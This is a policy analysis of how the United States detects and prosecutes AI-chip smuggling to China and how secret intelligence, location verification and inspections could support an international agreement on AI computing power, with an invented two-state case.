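Searching cuts a smuggler's risk by more than half, but he also spends time searching the 95 in every 100 shipments that have no tracker. If the remaining risk persuades him to give up, the government has stopped those shipments too, without installing anything in them. Using both large and small trackers, as in the 2024 shipment, would make searching even harder, since someone who finds the large one may stop before he finds the small one.

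A smuggler who finds a tracker learns that someone suspects him, which is more useful to him than knowing that trackers exist. Reuters' sources said that the authorities put trackers only in shipments under investigation. He can then abandon the shipment, warn his partners or put the tracker on a lorry going somewhere else. The agents may lose that case, but they can still use trackers in others.

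Even a tracker that nobody finds can't show that the American seller knew a box would reach Shenzhen, only that it did. To prove the seller knew, prosecutors need messages, payments or a witness.

### What prosecutors showed the court

The Los Angeles case concerned ALX Solutions, a three-person company in El Monte, California. The US Department of Justice accused Yang and Chuan Geng of using it to export chips illegally from October 2022 to July 2025. According to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, prosecutors said that firms in Hong Kong and China paid for the shipments, rather than the companies that received them. One Chinese company paid $1 million in January 2024. Agents also found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the export rules.

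This evidence bears directly on what the defendants knew, and it reveals little about secret methods, because any smuggler expects the police to read bank records and seized phones. But PC Gamer reports that agents seized the phones only about a week before the charges became news. By then the alleged smuggling had gone on for almost three years, so something else must have led the agents to the company. It could have been the odd payments, an informant or a tracker. Reuters quoted the affidavit but did not report that investigators had tracked any of ALX's shipments, and the text message shows only that the sender feared a tracker.

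Prosecutors also removed the sender's name, possibly to protect a witness, a continuing investigation, or someone they had not charged.

Prosecutors in Florida charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the defendants' names, ages and home towns. An announcement like this can warn other smugglers of arrests without explaining how investigators found the suspects.

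In March 2026, the Justice Department brought a much larger case, accusing three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. One was a co-founder of Super Micro, one of the companies whose servers had reportedly carried trackers. One of Reuters' sources had said that agents might tell a company about a tracker if the company was not under investigation, but they have good reason not to when they suspect its senior people.

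Like international inspectors, prosecutors can keep a tip secret and show only the evidence they then collect themselves, but this works only where American warrants apply. Because agents could search an office in El Monte but not a data centre in China, these cases reveal much more about the sellers than about the chips' final users.

### Claims about who has the chips

American officials and politicians have made claims about who uses the chips anyway. The US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed its model with Nvidia chips that the United States restricts, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

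Using restricted chips does not always involve smuggling. A company may have bought them before the United States restricted that model. It may also have rented them in another country, which the rules allowed until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026. The rules on which chips can be sold to China also change. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and by the following May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. If licensed H200s arrive, finding one in a Chinese data centre will no longer suggest that someone smuggled it.

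To prove smuggling, an accuser would have to say which chips a company had, where they were and when they arrived, and those details could expose the source.

Senator Mike Rounds's office said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million, and that some chips had reached military research institutions. The account in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* does not name the reports.

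The best public evidence of large-scale diversion came from journalists. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *New York Times* report that vendors were openly selling restricted H100 chips at a market in Shenzhen, and a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). He blamed leaks along a vast supply chain and said the company had never knowingly diverted its technology.

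Huang would not make the same admission about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report the conclusion but none of the intelligence behind it. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the allegations unfounded and a smear, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Huang told senators he did not believe the allegations.

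The officials' claim about the executive, even if true, would not show that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and that Nvidia and the Justice Department were both still investigating. On 23 November, without waiting for a verdict, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts the American goods a foreign company can receive. A government that controls the supply of a product can cut off a suspect without first persuading other countries to vote for it.

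Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. A blocked inspection is weak evidence of smuggling, but a supplier can act on it and explain the decision publicly without exposing an informant.

The government's silence about Megaspeed is harder to interpret. Commerce agents spent months investigating the company, but after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lawmakers later criticised the commerce secretary for not acting sooner, and his department said it had followed proper procedure. Officials may have been protecting an investigation or reluctant to trouble an important company, and outsiders could not tell which from the silence alone.

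### China's questions to Nvidia

In July 2025, a month before the tracker story, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to discuss the risk that its chips contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone else access or control them remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that its chips had any. China also criticised American proposals to make chip companies verify where their products were.

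A tracker in a shipping box reports where the box is. Unlike a backdoor, it cannot interfere with the chip's calculations, and the buyer can throw it away. But a Chinese customer who reads that someone has hidden devices inside servers cannot easily tell what else might be in there. Nvidia could truthfully deny installing anything and still lose the customer's trust. As with the Japanese listening post in 1983, some of the harm from the American operation may have fallen on a partner.

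### Checking a chip's location openly

If a chip can openly prove where it is, the government has no hidden device to protect. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, would move American enforcement in that direction. The bill did not specify a method, but Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described a popular one to Transformer. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server times the reply. Since a signal cannot travel faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

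greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server's request within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km from the server. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip should be there too. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, and he cannot have a different chip reply instead unless he has copied the secret key that identifies the first one.

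A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip has not gone far. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that it has, because a busy network or an indirect cable route also causes delay. A chip that does not reply at all may be in China or may be switched off, so inspectors would still have to visit.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to set up location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it would not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and that it would accept some of their existing security practices. Both reports can be right if companies must check where their chips are but may choose how. Checks that only ask customers for paperwork would be much easier to fool than a timed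 signal.

By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, along with two others on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. Congress was still considering the measures on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), and President Trump had not endorsed them. The Senate had separately passed a bill that promises whistleblowers confidentiality and 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information.

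Nvidia is tightening its checks before the law requires it to. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the company will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery. Nvidia has not said what will happen to providers that fail to comply.

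Unlike the trackers, this software is known to customers, but a foreign government may still object that it reports to an American agency. It also works best on companies that intend to stay in business. Grunewald says that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and send them on to China. Such a company may have disappeared by the time an auditor asks where its chips are.

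## Chip intelligence as evidence in an agreement on AI computing power

A compute agreement would apply to states that own AI chips, whereas American export rules apply to the companies that sell them. It would limit the computing power those states use for AI or require them to declare it. No such agreement is known to be in force, so no government has yet had to prove that another broke one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

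In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry announced the same two steps (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

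In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

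None of these announcements limits computing power or provides a way to check it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Even the incident channel will raise questions about secrecy, because a government that warns the other about an AI agent in its networks reveals that it could detect the agent. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

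### National intelligence as one layer of checking

Researchers' plans go well beyond what governments have agreed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres into national technical means, methods that need the suspected country's permission, and methods that depend on rules about the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services, which could use informants, intercepts and hacking.

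Intelligence services already exist and do not need the suspect's cooperation, whereas the hardware layers still need a lot of research. But other countries cannot easily verify what a spy agency tells them, and nobody knows how well the agencies would do against a state determined to hide its chips. Baker and colleagues would still leave spying to national governments, partly because an international agency would have to build the skills from nothing.

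They suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States and China to catch each other cheating, because each has an interest in doing so. This argument is stronger for detection than for disclosure, because a state that detects a violation may have other reasons to keep quiet. The United States did so about Pakistan's weapons programme in 1978, and about Syria's reactor for months in 2007 and 2008. A country that relied on Washington for warnings would not have known about either during that time.

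Baker and colleagues mostly leave aside the design of institutions, including who could read the raw intelligence. They note that an accused state may find it easier to trust a third party than its rival, but that a third party would have to depend on intelligence from major powers. Much of their paper is about keeping the inspected state's models, data and code confidential during inspections. The accuser's sources also need protection, which a well-designed sensor cannot provide.

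Under the proposal, the accuser would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like the one that handled complaints about Soviet missiles. If the answer did not settle the matter, inspectors could concentrate on the suspicious site, company or employees. They could then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allowed, up to reading the suspect's code. In an extreme case, they could demand that some or all of the suspect's AI data centres shut down during the investigation.

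The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone building superintelligent AI, would focus verification on chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Few companies make the chips and secret data centres may be hard to spot, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding those centres.

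MIRI has also published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which presents its numerical limits as guesses. Its commentary says that such details might not belong in a real treaty, just as members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked out their inspection arrangements separately with the IAEA. Some of those details, especially how much notice inspectors must give, could decide a dispute over secret evidence.

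Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that governments' willingness to make an agreement can depend on whether they could verify it. The Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

### An invented case: 20,000 extra chips

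Suppose two rival states, Northland and Southland, have signed an agreement on AI computing power. Each must declare all its AI chips, with serial numbers and locations, and admit inspectors from an international body. This case and all its figures are invented.

Northland declares 100,000 chips. Southland's intelligence service has secretly broken into a freight company's booking system and found signs that another 20,000 chips went to an undeclared site. With eight chips in each server, that is 2,500 servers. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs 30 megawatts. If a lorry can carry 50 servers, Northland could remove them all in 50 loads.

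Southland could be wrong, because the servers may have replaced broken ones, gone on to another country or stopped at the site on their way to a declared data centre. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, monitoring can miss a cheat but never implicates an honest state, whereas shipping records can lead to both mistakes.

| Southland's choice | What outsiders could check | What Northland would learn |
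|---|---|---|
| Complain in private | Nothing | That Southland suspects something, plus whatever the complaint reveals |
| Request an inspection | Inspectors could count the chips, if they are still there | Which site Southland knows about |
| Give the records to the international body | The body could check serial numbers and sales records, but everyone else would see only its conclusions | Little, until the body asks questions or requests a visit |
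| Publish the records | Journalists and other governments could look up the companies, flights and building | Probably which freight company Southland has penetrated |

#### The private complaint

An exact number in the complaint could give away the source. Suppose Northland has 26,000 undeclared chips and sent only 20,000 of them through the freight company that Southland is watching. If Southland complains about 20,000, Northland can look for the route that carried that many. Southland would do better to say "more than 10,000", because Northland would still need to answer that claim.

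Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first. This would let Northland end the dispute easily by producing its own records if it is innocent, but it would also give Northland time to move the chips if it is guilty, and Southland might lose the evidence. Asking first made sense for missile silos because nobody could move them while diplomats talked.

#### The inspection

Southland has to name the site to get inspectors there, so the length of the notice period is crucial. If Northland gets a week's notice, inspectors may find an empty hall with transformers and cooling equipment for 30 megawatts. They could work out that the hall had room for about 20,000 chips, but Northland could say that it was still waiting for a delivery or had built the hall for ordinary computing. At Fallujah in 1991, inspectors photographed Iraq's equipment only because they arrived while trucks were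 carrying it away.

Northland could also refuse to let the inspectors in. If the agreement required access, the refusal would itself be a violation that everyone could see, though it would not prove that Northland had extra chips.

#### The confidential handover

The international body already has the serial numbers of Northland's declared chips. If the freight records include serial numbers, the body can compare the two lists without telling Northland. It can also ask the manufacturer whether the numbers are genuine and who bought the chips. If the manufacturer confirms that it made the chips for a Northland customer, and the chips are not on Northland's list, the body has a good reason to ask where they are. It could cite the sales records without mentioning the freight company.

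If the numbers are on the list, Northland may be innocent, or it may have listed chips at declared data centres while keeping them at the secret site. In that case, one in five of the declared chips would be missing from its place. Inspectors who picked 20 chips at random from Northland's list would have only a small chance of finding all of them where they should be:

0.8²⁰ = about 1 per cent

Inspectors could make this check on any routine visit, so it would not tell Northland that anyone had seen the freight records.

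Southland would have to trust the body to keep the records secret, as governments have had to trust the IAEA. It would also have to accept that the body might find an innocent explanation and refuse to support the charge.

#### Publication

If Southland published the bookings, outsiders could compare them with flight records and company registers. But Northland could then switch freight companies, and so could anyone else whose shipments Southland had been watching. If Southland had obtained the bookings from an employee instead of a hacked computer, Northland could look for that employee.

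Southland could publish a commercial satellite picture of the site instead. This would protect the source, but the picture would show only a building with a large power supply, and readers would have to trust Southland's claim about the chips inside.

Southland would probably do best to give the records to the body, press for a short-notice inspection and publish only what the inspectors find. A private complaint is a better first step if Southland thinks it may have misread the records, or if Northland could not move the chips quickly.

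### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

A large data centre, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, stays in one place, takes a long time to build and needs a lot of equipment that a satellite can photograph. An accuser could point to it without revealing much about its own sources.

But Northland could split its extra chips between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could work together on a large training run. Northland would need four of these, and each would draw 7.5 megawatts on the invented case's figures. If it could make 20 sites of 1,000 chips work together, each would draw 1.5 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory.

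Between the world wars, the most successful attempt to limit arms covered only the building of capital ships, the largest warships. Coe and Vaynman attribute its success to spies being able to check compliance reliably, so no country had to admit inspectors. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard and is too large to move by road.

For chips, human sources may therefore matter more than satellites. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and both lists probably omit some of the people who built or maintained the data centres. A state that put a data centre underground or underwater to hide it from satellites would need specialist contractors, who might talk. But informants are also the sources that a government can least risk exposing. And as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may need to know about a violation.

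#### Records in private hands

Private companies hold much of the evidence about chips. Manufacturers know which ones they sold, cloud providers know who rents them, and electricity companies know how much power a building uses. In the Cold War, the Soviet government controlled most of the comparable records about its missiles, and the Americans had to spy to learn what those records contained.

Company records could ease the disclosure dilemma. If a manufacturer's invoices prove the same point as an intercept, the accuser can publish the invoices instead. But companies have customers to protect and sometimes a financial interest in the result, and a company in Northland would have to obey Northland's government. An accused state would also have reason to doubt records from an American manufacturer, which is subject to the US government's authority.

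#### Control of the supply

The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips, so they can start from the number of chips made and try to account for each one. No government could do this for Soviet missiles, because the Soviet Union made its own.

Even good accounting would leave many chips missing. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If inspectors could account for 98 per cent of 2 million chips, 40,000 would be missing, twice as many as Northland's secret stock. Most of the missing chips might be broken, in storage or wrongly recorded, so the accuser would need specific intelligence to say that a particular state had them.

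The advantage is also one-sided. American officials can ask American companies about chips bound for China, but China has no similar way to count the chips in American data centres and would have to rely on inspectors or its own spies. The American advantage will shrink if China makes more of its own chips, because a chip that a Chinese company makes and sells in China may never appear in an American company's records. On 20 November Bessent said that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while China built up its own industry, although he thought that industry was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

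### From hidden trackers to declared checks

If an agreement required every chip to carry a location device, removing one would itself be a violation, whereas a smuggler who finds and discards a hidden tracker breaks no promise by doing so. The accuser could point to the missing signal, which both sides could see, and keep its secret sources out of the argument. Baker and colleagues suggest that failing to cooperate with a check could also count as a procedural violation. The exchange of telemetry recordings under START I had a similar advantage.

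Inspectors would still need secret intelligence even if chips carried declared devices. The devices could show whether a declared chip had moved, but Northland would be unlikely to fit them to chips it was hiding. Manufacturers could build them into every new chip, but this would not help with chips already sold or with a state that made its own. Secret shipping records would still help inspectors decide where to look. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to make some details of the checks public and keep others confidential, so that a cheating state has to worry about methods it does not know.

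The devices would also have to resist government tampering. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the chip's secret key as the main weakness. Their simpler alternative, using inspectors and cameras, could start immediately if the states agreed to admit inspectors.

China has good reason to distrust tools that the United States developed to keep chips away from it. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American officials raised the dangers of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips and on renting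 them abroad.

A system that shows Washington where every chip is would help it enforce those restrictions, but in a war it could also provide a list of data centres to bomb. American promises to use the information only for verification might not reassure Beijing, since the United States reportedly used UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq to spy for its own purposes. China's fears could be well founded even if it exaggerated them to avoid inspection.

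Some changes would make the system easier to accept. Both countries could examine the devices and fit them outside the chips, so neither would have to trust the other's chip designs. The system could also cover American data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any mechanism that can enforce a rule as well as check it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. They also argue that the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries if it could verify how buyers used the chips. China might then get more chips in return for accepting the checks.

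The objection is therefore much stronger against checks that American officials control than against checks that both countries design and undergo. But Washington has given little sign that it would accept joint checks. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports.

Even with shared devices, the two governments would have to decide what to do about chips already smuggled into China. A Chinese company that declared them would be giving American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers, so it would have a reason to hide them even if China was well below its limit. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, but the United States would then have to give up some of its smuggling cases.
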